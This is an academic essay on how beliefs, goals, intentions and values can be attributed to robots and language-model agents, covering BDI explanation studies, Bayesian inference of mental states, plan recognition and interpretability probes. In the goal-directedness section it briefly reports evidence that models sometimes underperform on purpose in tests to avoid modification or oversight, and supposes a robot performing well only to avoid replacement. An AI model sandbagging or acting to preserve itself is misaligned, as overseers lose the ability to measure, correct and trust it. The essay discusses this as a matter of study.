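Someone could object that these weights are only a utility function and that calling them values adds nothing. The objection is partly right for this robot, because the formula gives every plan a number and the robot always chooses the plan with the best one. The same is true of Cranefield and colleagues' care robot.

But the robot's values can take the form of a utility function and still differ from its goals. The goal determines which plans are worth comparing, and the robot uses the weights to compare them. The same weights apply when it has a different goal, so we can use them, but not the total costs of 13 and 9, to predict which way the robot would go with the first-aid kit.

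Beaudoin and Sloman give a more radical reply: some evaluations don't have numbers at all. They describe an administrator who won't tolerate unjustified discrimination. If he sees that a proposal would lead to it, he opposes the proposal or tries to change it. He needn't have a number in mind, though we could represent his attitude by giving discrimination an enormous or infinite negative value. They also argue that someone may be unable to compare two goals because one serves her health, the other serves her friendships, and she has no common scale for the two. Finally, they claim that a common scale would make people's rankings transitive, so that anyone who ranked A above B and B above C would also rank A above C, and that people's rankings aren't always transitive.

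The point about transitivity is the weakest of these. A person with intransitive rankings may have made a mistake, and a defender of utility functions could say that these functions describe how she *should* rank her goals. The case where she has no common scale for her goals is harder to dismiss. Suppose Leah can't decide between an evening's swim and dinner with her sister. If the two had equal utility, a slightly better dinner would lead her to choose dinner. Often such a small improvement doesn't decide it, which suggests that she hasn't ranked the options, even as equal. She will have to do something that evening, and afterwards we could write down a utility function that fits her choice, but it would include a comparison she never made.

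The objection therefore works better for some agents than for others. We know the delivery robot has a utility function because somebody programmed it with one. A person's values have the same form only if she can compare everything she cares about.

### Valuings in explanations

An agent that represents its evaluations can mention them when it explains its actions. The psychologist Bertram Malle found that people explain their own actions with beliefs, desires and what he called *valuings*, which directly indicate positive or negative feelings towards an action or its outcome. For example, someone might explain a winter walk by saying she likes snow. Malle argued that valuings are distinct from beliefs and goals.

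In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues added valuings to a program that explains the behaviour of BDI agents. In their example, Jo is visiting another university and wants coffee. He can get bad free coffee from a kitchen if he has a staff card, good free coffee from a colleague's office if she is in, or very good but expensive coffee from a shop. If he goes to the shop, the program explains his choice by the belief that made the shop possible (he had money), the belief that ruled out the office (his colleague was out), and his preference for the shop's coffee over the kitchen's.

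In a first study, 109 people ranked five explanations of what happened in the coffee example. They preferred explanations that combined valuings with beliefs, and ones that made a specific comparison, such as that this coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. Explanations that gave only beliefs ranked lower, as did those that gave the goal and the beliefs that made the action possible.

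*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) describes a second study in which participants imagined that a phone assistant called SAM had unexpectedly bought them a bus ticket home, although they usually walked or cycled. They then ranked five explanations made up of different combinations of beliefs, desires, valuings and *links*. A link relates one action to a later one, such as buying a ticket in order to take the bus. One valuing was that the bus was the quickest way home and that SAM believed speed mattered most to the user.

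| Component | Change in the odds that people preferred an explanation containing it |
|---|---|
| Valuings | +1002.3% |
| Beliefs | +127% |
| Desires | +71.6% |
| Links | −68.65% |

Including a valuing therefore multiplied the odds by about eleven. The result for links is less informative, because the only one of the five explanations that contained links was also the longest. People ranked an explanation with both valuings and beliefs highest, above a shorter one with only valuings, so they didn't simply prefer short explanations.

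These studies show that people like explanations with valuings, but they don't show that such explanations help people predict what the agent will do next. Winikoff (2026) gives some reason for caution in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, which extends the program to answer questions about why an agent did one thing *instead of* another. If somebody asks why Jo used his own staff card, the full explanation has six parts, including that his colleague was out and that he preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the question is why he used his own card instead of borrowing one, only two parts remain, that he had a card and that he preferred to use it. There was some evidence that people preferred these shorter answers and trusted the system more when they got them. But explanations as such had no clear benefit, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none.

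A reported valuing can also be uninformative. In the basic version of Winikoff's method, if an agent could have chosen another option and didn't, the program reports that the agent valued that option less. Suppose a robot takes the long corridor only because that plan comes first in a file. The program would report that the robot preferred the long corridor, which tells us only that it went that way. The coffee program can give more informative reports because its plans include the quality, cost and distance of each coffee. If it reports that Jo chose the shop because quality matters most to him, we can test this by making the office coffee better than the shop's and seeing whether he still goes to the shop.

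## Inferring mental attitudes from behaviour

An office worker sees the delivery robot roll past a crowded lift and take the stairs. The robot may believe that the lift is broken, or it may be reluctant to squeeze in among the passengers. Perhaps neither is true, and the plan for the stairs comes first in its program. An agent's actions depend on its beliefs and wants together, so a single action fits many combinations of the two.

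*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and thought the library was open. But he may have been almost sure that it was closed and needed the book so badly that he went anyway. The less confident we think Harold was of getting a book, the more we have to suppose he wanted one. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may instead have known that the library was closed and come to use the night drop box.

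### Two trips up the stairs

An observer can still work out which explanations an action makes more likely. Suppose exactly one of three hypotheses about the robot is true: it believes the lift is broken, it disfavours disturbing people, or neither. The observer starts with a probability for each hypothesis and estimates how likely the robot would be to take the stairs if that hypothesis were true. Using Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies these two numbers for each hypothesis, then divides each product by the sum of all three so that the updated probabilities add up to 1.

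For the belief about the lift, the product is 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. The products for the other two hypotheses are 0.14 and 0.05, so the total is 0.475, and 0.285 divided by 0.475 is 0.60. Somebody then shows the robot that the lift works. On its next errand the lift is crowded again, and the robot takes the stairs again:

| Hypothesis | At the start | Chance of stairs, first trip | After first trip | Chance of stairs, second trip | After second trip |
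|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the lift is broken | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Disfavours disturbing people | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

(The last column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

After the first trip, the false belief that the lift is broken is the best explanation. After the second, it is much less likely than the reluctance to disturb people. The first row then gives the probability that the robot believed the lift was broken when it first took the stairs, not that it believes so now. If that belief was its only reason, a robot that has since learned the lift works should behave like one that never had a reason to take the stairs, so the probability that it takes them falls from 0.95 to 0.10.

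The chance in the second row stays at 0.70 because a working lift is no evidence against the robot avoiding people. The belief and the aversion differ in direction of fit, since only the belief represents the lift as being a certain way. If the robot learned that all the passengers were about to get out, it would probably take the lift, but it would still be just as averse to disturbing people.

The calculation assumes that the robot accepts the correction. Agents sometimes keep a belief despite evidence against it, as Fred does with his belief that it won't rain. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the robot still believes the lift is broken. The chance of stairs in the first row is then 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.27, and the final probabilities are about 0.43, 0.54 and 0.03. The second trip is now much weaker evidence, so it is worth checking what the robot has learned before drawing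 conclusions from its route.

The result also depends on which hypotheses we consider. Suppose we take 0.05 from the prior probability of "neither" and give it to the hypothesis that the robot takes the stairs from habit, with a 0.95 chance of doing so on every trip. After the two trips, the probability of habit is about 0.26, and the probability of the aversion falls to 0.56. A third trip with an empty lift would help distinguish habit from the other hypotheses. A robot with the habit would almost certainly still take the stairs, while under each of the other hypotheses it would probably take the lift. If the robot takes the lift, the probability of habit drops to about 0.02.

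### Predicting what a rational agent would do

The chances of 0.95 and 0.70 came from asking what a sensible robot would do if it had that belief or that aversion. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the *intentional stance*, also the title of his 1987 book. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants according to those beliefs. An engineer could instead predict the robot's route from its program. The office worker has never seen the program, so the intentional stance is more useful to her. She infers the robot's attitudes by reasoning backwards from its route to the beliefs and wants that would make that route sensible.

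Computers can do part of this through *plan recognition*, which means working out an agent's goals and plans from its actions. Earlier programs usually compared the actions with a library of known plans. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, replaced the library with a planner, a program that finds a sequence of actions for reaching a goal. In their method, a goal explains the observed actions if at least one of the lowest-cost plans for it includes them in the order observed. To test a goal, the program compares the lowest cost of achieving it by any plan with the lowest cost of achieving it by a plan that includes those actions in that order. If the two costs are equal, the program keeps the goal as a possible explanation.

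In one example, an agent is rearranging six lettered blocks into a tower that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray". It takes T off A, takes R off E, and then picks up T. The shortest plan for each word takes 14 actions. Only a plan for "tray" can include the three observed actions and still take 14, so the agent must be spelling "tray".

This test is too strict for agents that make mistakes, because a single wasted step can rule out every goal. In a later paper, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, calculate probabilities instead. Let $c(G,O)$ be the lowest cost of achieving goal $G$ with a plan that includes the observed actions $O$, and $c(G,\bar{O})$ the lowest cost with a plan that doesn't. Then:

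$$\Delta = c(G,O) - c(G,\bar{O}), \qquad P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta\Delta}}$$

The larger the positive number $\beta$, the more reliably the agent chooses the lower-cost option. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal.

Suppose an agent on a grid can move one square at a time up, down, left or right, and its first move is up. It has three possible goals further up the grid, one straight ahead, one to the left and one to the right. A shortest route to each goal can start with a move up, so all three pass the stricter test. But an agent that wanted the middle goal and didn't move up first would have to step sideways and come back, which takes two extra moves. So $\Delta$ is −2 for the middle goal and 0 for the other two. If $\beta$ is 1, the chance of moving up is about 0.88 for the middle goal and 0.5 for the others. If the goals were equally likely at the start, the middle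 one now has a probability of about 0.47 and the others about 0.27 each.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on block towers that could spell any of 20 words. When the program received only 10 per cent of the actions in a plan, the true goal was always among those it ranked most likely, but on average six goals tied for first place. With 70 per cent of the actions, the average fell to 1.27. These results came from a planner that finds optimal plans, which took about 20 to 30 minutes per problem. A faster planner, whose plans were good but not necessarily optimal, did nearly as well once it had 30 per cent of the actions.

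This method can't attribute the robot's first trip to a false belief, because it assumes that the agent and the observer both know everything about the starting situation. If the observer knows that the lift works, the program treats the robot as knowing it too, and may infer that the robot is delivering something to a landing on the stairs. In *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, Ramírez and Geffner extended the approach to agents that can't observe everything, but the observer must still share the agent's model of the situation, except for the agent's goal.

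### Inferring beliefs and desires together

People easily explain others' actions by attributing false beliefs to them. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested a model of how people do this, Bayesian theory of mind, in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In their main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

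Most people conclude that he likes Mexican food best and thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building. He was trying to reach a truck that wasn't there, so an observer who considered only the trucks present would fail to identify his goal.

The model represents the student's beliefs as probabilities for what is in the far spot, and his desires as a number for each truck. Each step he takes has a small cost. For a single action, the calculation is:

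$$\Pr(B_0,B_1,D,P,S \mid A) \propto \Pr(A \mid B_1,D)\,\Pr(B_1 \mid P,B_0)\,\Pr(P \mid S)\,\Pr(B_0,D,S)$$

The last factor is the observer's starting probability for the student's initial beliefs $B_0$, his desires $D$ and the situation $S$. The other factors, from right to left, are the chance that the student sees $P$ in that situation, the chance that seeing it changes his beliefs to $B_1$, and the chance that he then takes action $A$. The model assumes that he usually takes the best action but sometimes a worse one.

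In the first experiment, 16 participants watched animations of such walks. The researchers varied the buildings, the starting point, the path and the trucks present. Participants rated on seven-point scales how much the student liked each truck and what he had thought was in the far spot before he set off. The researchers then compared the average ratings with the model's predictions for 73 scenarios, leaving out five in which no rational student would have taken the path. They also tested three simpler models:

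| Model | Correlation with desire ratings | Correlation with belief ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Rule based only on his movements | 0.62 | 0.77 |

When the researchers averaged the ratings within seven basic types of scenario, the full model's correlations rose to 0.97 and 0.91. Removing beliefs from the model also worsened its predictions about desires, as one would expect if people infer the two together.

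The movement rule did about as well as the full model on beliefs, so the first experiment is weak evidence that people reason about beliefs in the way the model does. A second experiment gives better evidence. Three food carts were hidden from participants, who had to infer the carts' locations from the path of someone looking for his favourite. The full model's correlation with participants' judgements was 0.91 and the movement rule's was 0.61, even though the researchers had fitted the rule separately to each experiment.

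These correlations measure agreement with people's judgements. The experiments therefore support a theory of how people attribute beliefs and desires, but they can't establish how often such attributions are correct, because the student is a triangle in an animation and has no beliefs.

The model also doesn't distinguish the kinds of attitude that BDI theories do. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their 2011 version doesn't separate general desires from goals or intentions at a particular moment. The student seems to have the goal first of finding out what is behind the building and then of going back, but the model predicts his path without representing either goal. The number for Mexican food could represent a lasting preference or a passing craving, and one lunchtime isn't enough to tell which. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) add plans in *Grounding Language about Belief in a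 Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, using joint inferences about goals, beliefs and plans to explain how people talk about what others believe.

### Why behaviour alone isn't enough

All these methods assume that the agent is at least roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observation can show how rational an agent is without further assumptions.

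A reward function $R$ and a planner $p$ together describe an agent. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes, so it can be any function from reward functions to policies. A planner and a reward function fit the agent's behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is the agent's policy.

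The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes them fit. The proof is short:

1. Take any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$.
2. Let $p$ be the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.
3. Then $p(R) = \pi$, so the pair fits the behaviour perfectly.

The planner in the proof ignores what the agent wants, but there are other ways to fit the same behaviour. Suppose the delivery robot takes the stairs whenever the lift is crowded and otherwise takes the lift. Each of these descriptions predicts exactly what it does:

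| What the robot wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| to disturb few people and lose little time | it picks the best route |
| to disturb many people and lose a lot of time | it picks the worst route |
| nothing | it follows a fixed routine |
| to do exactly what it does in each situation | it picks the action with the highest immediate reward |

We could learn more about the robot's policy by observing a thousand more trips, but we still couldn't tell which row of the table is correct, because the theorem already assumes that we know what the robot would do in every situation.

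Choosing the simplest description that fits does not show whether the robot is trying to spare people or to disturb them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. We can calculate the policy from a planner and a reward function, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. The third and fourth rows add very little to the policy, so they are about as simple as a fitting description can be. The second row is the first with two signs reversed, so those two are about equally complex.

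This part of the argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since the description we prefer could be one character long in an invented one. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible description of a human being is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias.

We need an assumption about how the agent plans or what it is likely to want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and argue that people must share some of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. If we assume that the robot usually picks routes that serve its wants, we can rule out the second and third rows. To rule out the fourth, in which the robot is perfectly rational, we also need to restrict what it might want. The food-truck model does this by representing the student's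 desires as one number for each truck, so he can't want to walk along a particular path for its own sake.

If we assume that people make only random mistakes, we may infer the wrong preferences. Someone who puts off his tax return every year, and regrets it every time, is making a systematic mistake, but under this assumption we may infer that he enjoys paying late. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who infer people's preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too little weight to the future. This is an improvement, but it works only if the model includes the right bias.

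Looking inside the agent can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but he is betting very confidently, and she calls, which ends the hand. If she judges her chances by the cards, she expects to win and wants the money. If she judges them by Bob's confidence, she expects to lose and wants to flatter him by letting him win. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and the call is consistent with both. If we could read the procedure she follows, and knew what each part of it represented, we could see which way she estimates her chances. Working out what the parts represent is often easy for a hand-written program with labelled variables, and much harder for a brain.

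The calculation about the stairs can still be useful, but the theorem shows that its figure of 0.75 depends on our prior assumption that a robot that disfavours disturbing people will usually avoid them.

### Intended effects and side effects

Even if we know what an agent wants and believes, we may still need to work out which effects of its action it intended. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define this in terms of cause and effect. An agent intends to cause an outcome $o$ by doing $a$ if, were some alternative action $a'$ guaranteed to cause $o$ as well, $a'$ would be at least as good for the agent. In the simplest case:

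$$U(a) \le U_o(a')$$

Here $U(a)$ is the value the agent expects from $a$, and $U_o(a')$ is the value it expects from $a'$ if $o$ is guaranteed to happen anyway.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to him and the garage is worth 4, so the fire is worth 10 − 4 = 6. If he were guaranteed the payment without a fire, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10. This is more than 6, so he would no longer want to start the fire, which shows that he intends to get the payment. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0. He would still want to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

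Some actions have several reasons, none of which is enough by itself. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax, and the charity also signs her up for its newsletter. Suppose the donation costs her 3 and each of the three benefits is worth 2, so donating is worth 3 overall. If one benefit were guaranteed, keeping her money would be worth only 2, less than donating, but if any two were guaranteed, it would be worth 4. Ward and colleagues therefore allow a *set* of outcomes to pass the test, provided that no smaller part of the set would pass. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a set, but the newsletter doesn't, because any set that passes with it would also pass without it.

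This condition also handles welcome side effects. If Bob dislikes Alice and the loss of her car is worth 1 to him, the fire is worth 7. Guaranteeing him the payment would still be enough to stop him, so he still doesn't intend to destroy the car. If the loss is worth 5, the fire is worth 11, and he would give up the fire only if both the payment and the loss of the car were guaranteed. He then intends both. This seems right, since he would now burn down a garage worth 4 just to destroy the car.

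The definition also counts necessary means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it could skip that step if it already had them. The definition correctly implies that Ann doesn't intend her toothache, since she would still want her filling even if she were guaranteed a toothache at home. Rao and Georgeff's logic left the modeller to decide which extra worlds to include, whereas here the answer follows from Ann's values and her beliefs about causes.

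The definition covers only the intention with which an agent acts. Ward and colleagues set aside intentions for the future, which were Bratman's main concern. The definition therefore does not distinguish between two robots that are both climbing to deliver a parcel but differ in how often they reconsider.

An observer usually doesn't know the agent's values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, which they try out on trained models. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that this test agrees with the original definition if the agent makes the best choice whichever outcome is guaranteed, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. These are strong assumptions about how the agent plans, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect. The observer also has to understand the situation as the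 agent does. If the robot doesn't know that its parcel has already reached the office, it will keep climbing even though delivery was its only aim.

We can use the test on the robot that passed the crowded lift. When the lift is empty, the robot can take it without disturbing anyone. If it now takes the lift, it was probably using the stairs to avoid disturbing people. If it still takes the stairs, it had some other reason, such as believing that the lift was broken.

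### Four interventions

Changing the situation usually tells an observer more than watching the same errand again. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, use an inferred goal to predict what an agent will do when its environment changes, and an observer can make such changes on purpose. Suppose the robot is climbing the stairs with a parcel for the fourth floor, having passed a crowded lift:

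| Intervention | Example | If the robot changes what it does | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a belief | Show it that the lift works | It takes the lift, so it was probably climbing because of the false belief | It had another reason, or it didn't take in the correction |
| Supply the outcome by other means | Give it an identical parcel's worth of success: a colleague delivers the contents, and the robot learns this | It turns back, so it was climbing to get the delivery made | Delivery wasn't its only reason for climbing, or wasn't a reason at all |
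| Block the chosen means | Close the stairs | It finds another way up, so the stairs were only a means | It was set on using the stairs, or it knows no other route |
| Change the task | Send it to collect the post from another floor | It takes a crowded lift, so its reluctance may have been specific to the first errand | It avoids the crowded lift again, which suggests a lasting aversion or a habit |

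The results are easier to interpret if only one thing changes at a time, so the new errand should be no more urgent than the parcel. Greater urgency could outweigh the aversion, as it did with the first-aid kit.

We can also learn about the robot's aversion to disturbing people by blocking the stairs. A robot that only wants to deliver the parcel will take the first lift with any room. One that also wants to avoid disturbing people may let two crowded lifts go and take the third, if it still has time to deliver the parcel before noon.

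A robot that wanted to disturb people, but always chose the least effective way of doing so, could behave in the same way in all four cases. Nobody takes this possibility seriously, because we expect engineers to build delivery robots that choose routes that serve the robots' goals. That expectation comes from what we know about engineers, and no further test of the robot's behaviour could replace it.

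## Beliefs, goals and values in language-model agents

The engineers who program a delivery robot decide what it stores as beliefs and as intentions. Anyone with the source code can find "take the stairs" in its list of intentions. A language model has no such list. It is a large neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word.

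*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a language model generates text. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and changes these numbers over many layers, moving information from earlier tokens to later ones. It then uses the last token's numbers to compute a probability for each possible next token. A program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

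Training sets the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine what each layer does. The model first learns to predict the next token in existing text, and later training rewards answers that people rate highly. Training doesn't specify whether the network should have beliefs or where it should store them. The weights usually stay fixed once the model is in use, so during a conversation it can learn only from its *context*, the text currently available to it.

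A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly runs a language model, carries out the actions the model writes, and adds the results to the model's context. The agent's instructions, notes and plans are all text in that context.

### Adding labels to a language model

*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) presents an ontology that could give language models the labels they lack. An ontology here is a formal vocabulary with rules about how its terms fit together, and this one has 22 classes and 71 relations. Beliefs, desires and intentions are separate classes, and nothing can belong to more than one of them. A belief can motivate a desire, and an intention can specify a plan, which addresses a goal. Each state can have a justification and a period of validity, so a user could ask which intentions an agent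 had at noon and what justified them.

The ontology was tested on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, using everyday tasks from to-do lists. GPT-4o did each test once with the ontology in its prompt and once without. In nine of the tests, it had to reason about an agent's mental states or find inconsistencies. In two of the nine, the ontology helped it find inconsistencies it had otherwise missed. In the other seven, the ontology made no difference to its conclusions.

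In one test, GPT-4o flagged checking into a hotel while at home as impossible, both with and without the ontology. It also flagged buying water filters at work, but only with the ontology. This may not be an improvement, since someone could order water filters from her desk.

During these tests, GPT-4o also wrote statements about an agent's mental states, such as its beliefs and intentions. The agent was an imaginary person trying to check into a hotel, so these statements didn't control anything GPT-4o did. Zuppiroli and colleagues connected the ontology to SEMAS, a reasoning program that turns such statements into an agent's beliefs and the agent's mental states back into statements. The statements are then much more like the robot's labelled stores, because a program reads and acts on them.

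### Is a written plan an intention?

Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot, and at 11:30 it writes in its context, "Take the stairs and hand over the parcel by noon." The same sentence could appear in a log of what another robot did. Whether it expresses an intention or records an action depends on how the agent uses it, as with the identical lists of Anscombe's shopper and detective.

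A programmer could also name a list "intentions" in a BDI program and never write any code that reads it. But in a working BDI program, an interpreter takes steps from the list according to fixed rules that an engineer can read. A language model's plan is only one influence on its next token, along with its weights and the rest of its context.

If the plan in the robot's context works as an intention in Bratman's sense, the robot should look for the stairs, turn down errands that would make it late, and not reconsider the plan on every landing. We could also change "stairs" to "lift" in the plan before the robot sets off. If it then heads for the lift, the text was guiding it. If it still heads for the stairs, the text may have been only a record, or the robot may have noticed that somebody had changed it.

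The written plan by itself is therefore a record, not an intention. If the model reliably acts on the plan, fills in the details and rejects conflicting options, the record and these dispositions together function as an intention.

An agent's plan can outlast the agent's memory of making it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied a group of OpenAI's agents whose software environment sometimes reset without warning. A reset returned an agent's own memory to an earlier state, but messages it had posted elsewhere survived, and some agents seem to have begun saving their notes there for this reason. After a reset, an agent could find a plan that it had no memory of making and would have to decide whether to follow it.

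### Finding beliefs inside a model

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that to understand an AI system we need to find its propositional attitudes. Finding which concepts are active inside it isn't enough, because *kill* and *humans* are active both in "Kill humans" and in "Don't kill humans". Finding the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or have the goal of causing one.

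His long-term aim is *thought logging*, in which a second program lists a system's attitudes as they change. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with 80 per cent confidence that moving its queen to a certain square will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. BDI theorists would call the second goal an intention, because the program has settled on it as a means to the first. A log that labelled both as goals would omit this distinction.

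Chalmers suggests that a network's occurrent attitudes are in its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a text) and its standing attitudes are in its weights. Researchers often study the activations with a *probe*, a small separate model. They train the probe on the activations for sentences they know to be true or false, then test whether it can classify new sentences as true or false from their activations alone.

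But a probe can be accurate without having found a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein report that Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 probes were over 80 per cent accurate on a set of common facts. The set included sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated ones such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations in earlier work, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after they trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had apparently detected something that usually accompanied truth in the original sentences.

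Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four standards for judging how belief-like a representation is. The first is accuracy on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. The second is coherence, which Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed. A model that represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also represent "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Researchers can test this without knowing where the cup is. However, coherence alone can't identify belief, because a representation of what most Westerners believe might pass the same tests.

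The third standard, uniformity, requires the model to represent truth in the same way across different subjects. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found some evidence that models do not always do this. In some cases, the pattern of activity that marked truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities.

The last standard is that the model uses the representation. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain, and researchers alter its activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If it now recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation to choose its answer. This standard is close to the functional definition that Sloman and his colleagues gave.

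A network trained on the board game Othello meets this standard unusually well. Chalmers describes a 2023 study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues used a probe to work out which squares held black or white tiles from the network's activity. When they altered the activity to represent a white tile in place of a black one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board.

Editing a larger model, GPT-J, gave a more mixed result. Meng and colleagues changed the model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also recommended flying to Rome to see the tower. But when later researchers prompted it with "Rome has a tower called", it didn't complete the sentence with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit carried over to some related prompts but not all, so it fell short of changing a full belief.

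None of the four standards tests whether the state changes when the evidence does. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be over time, partly because methods for measuring this were still undeveloped. This is a large omission for BDI models, because their agents have to revise their beliefs as the world changes.

Probes are also harder to use for goals. Researchers can use the facts to label the training data for a belief probe, but not for a goal probe, because goals have the opposite direction of fit. To label goals, they would first need independent evidence of what the model wanted, which is what they hoped to get from the probe.

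### How far a model pursues a goal

Some of this evidence comes from behaviour. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities towards a goal it has been given. The paper separates this from performance, because a model can fail at a task either because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use it.

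As a simplified example, suppose the model that controls the delivery robot picks the right parcel 90 per cent of the time and finds the right office 80 per cent of the time when each is its only task. If it used both abilities fully and its mistakes were independent, it would complete 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of its deliveries. If it completes only 50 per cent, it achieves about 69 per cent of what its abilities seem to allow.

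Everitt and colleagues tested leading models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Their paper dates from April 2025, so the result may not hold for later models.

The model may also fall short because it can't combine two abilities that it has separately, rather than because it didn't try hard enough. Someone who can juggle and ride a unicycle may fall off when she tries to do both, however motivated she is. To tell which explanation is right, the researchers would have to know whether the model could do the combined task.

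Measuring goal-directedness by degrees also adds to the BDI account, because Rao and Georgeff's logic can't express that the robot has the goal of delivering the parcel but makes little effort to do so.

A high score wouldn't show that the model had only the goal in its instructions, because a system with the wrong objectives may still appear helpful when being helpful serves those objectives. For example, a robot that wanted to stay in service might deliver every parcel on time to avoid being replaced. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives this as a reason to examine a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. The paper also cites evidence that models sometimes perform badly on purpose during a test, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. Everitt's method might then count a model as weakly goal-directed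 when it was strongly directed towards a different goal.

### Goal drift

An agent may follow its instructions well at first and then gradually depart from them, which researchers call *goal drift*. Arike and colleagues (2025) tested for this over sequences of more than 100,000 tokens in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, drifted little, and concluded that their test was too simple to measure reliably how prone such a model is to drift.

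An agent that drifts moves away from its goal without finding it impossible or having a reason to change it, unlike an agent that gives up a goal under a commitment strategy. For example, a robot might stop to help someone find a meeting room, then help somebody else, and by noon be acting as the building's guide.

Low drift therefore isn't enough to show that an agent has a good commitment strategy. A blindly committed robot would score very well on a test of drift, but it would keep taking the parcel upstairs after the sender had asked for it back. A better test would include both distractions that the agent should ignore and changes that should make it stop.

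Arike and colleagues studied only goals given in a prompt, not those acquired in training, because language-model agents usually get their goals from written instructions. If such an agent drifts from its goal while the instruction is still in its context, the model's use of the instruction must have changed, since the text has not. This is another reason not to equate the text with the intention. It also means a reminder could correct the drift even if it added no new information.

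### Favouring and disfavouring

Neither kind of test reveals much about what a model favours or disfavours. The delivery robot's reluctance to disturb people would also be hard to record in Chalmers's thought log, because each entry needs a proposition and the reluctance is directed at a kind of thing. He allows for generalised attitudes, but admits that attitudes towards objects stretch the term. He suggests keeping the log finite by recording only currently active attitudes, but such a log would omit the reluctance whenever the corridors were empty.

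Other methods can find features that aren't propositions. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet with a *sparse auto-encoder*, a second network that describes each pattern of activity in the model as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Their largest auto-encoder had 34 million features, with only around 100 active at a time. Just under half of the features seemed to have a meaning that people could understand. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

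This doesn't show that the model liked the bridge, since someone terrified of bridges may also talk about them constantly. To show that the feature represented liking, the researchers would need to see the model choose or defend the bridge as well as mention it.

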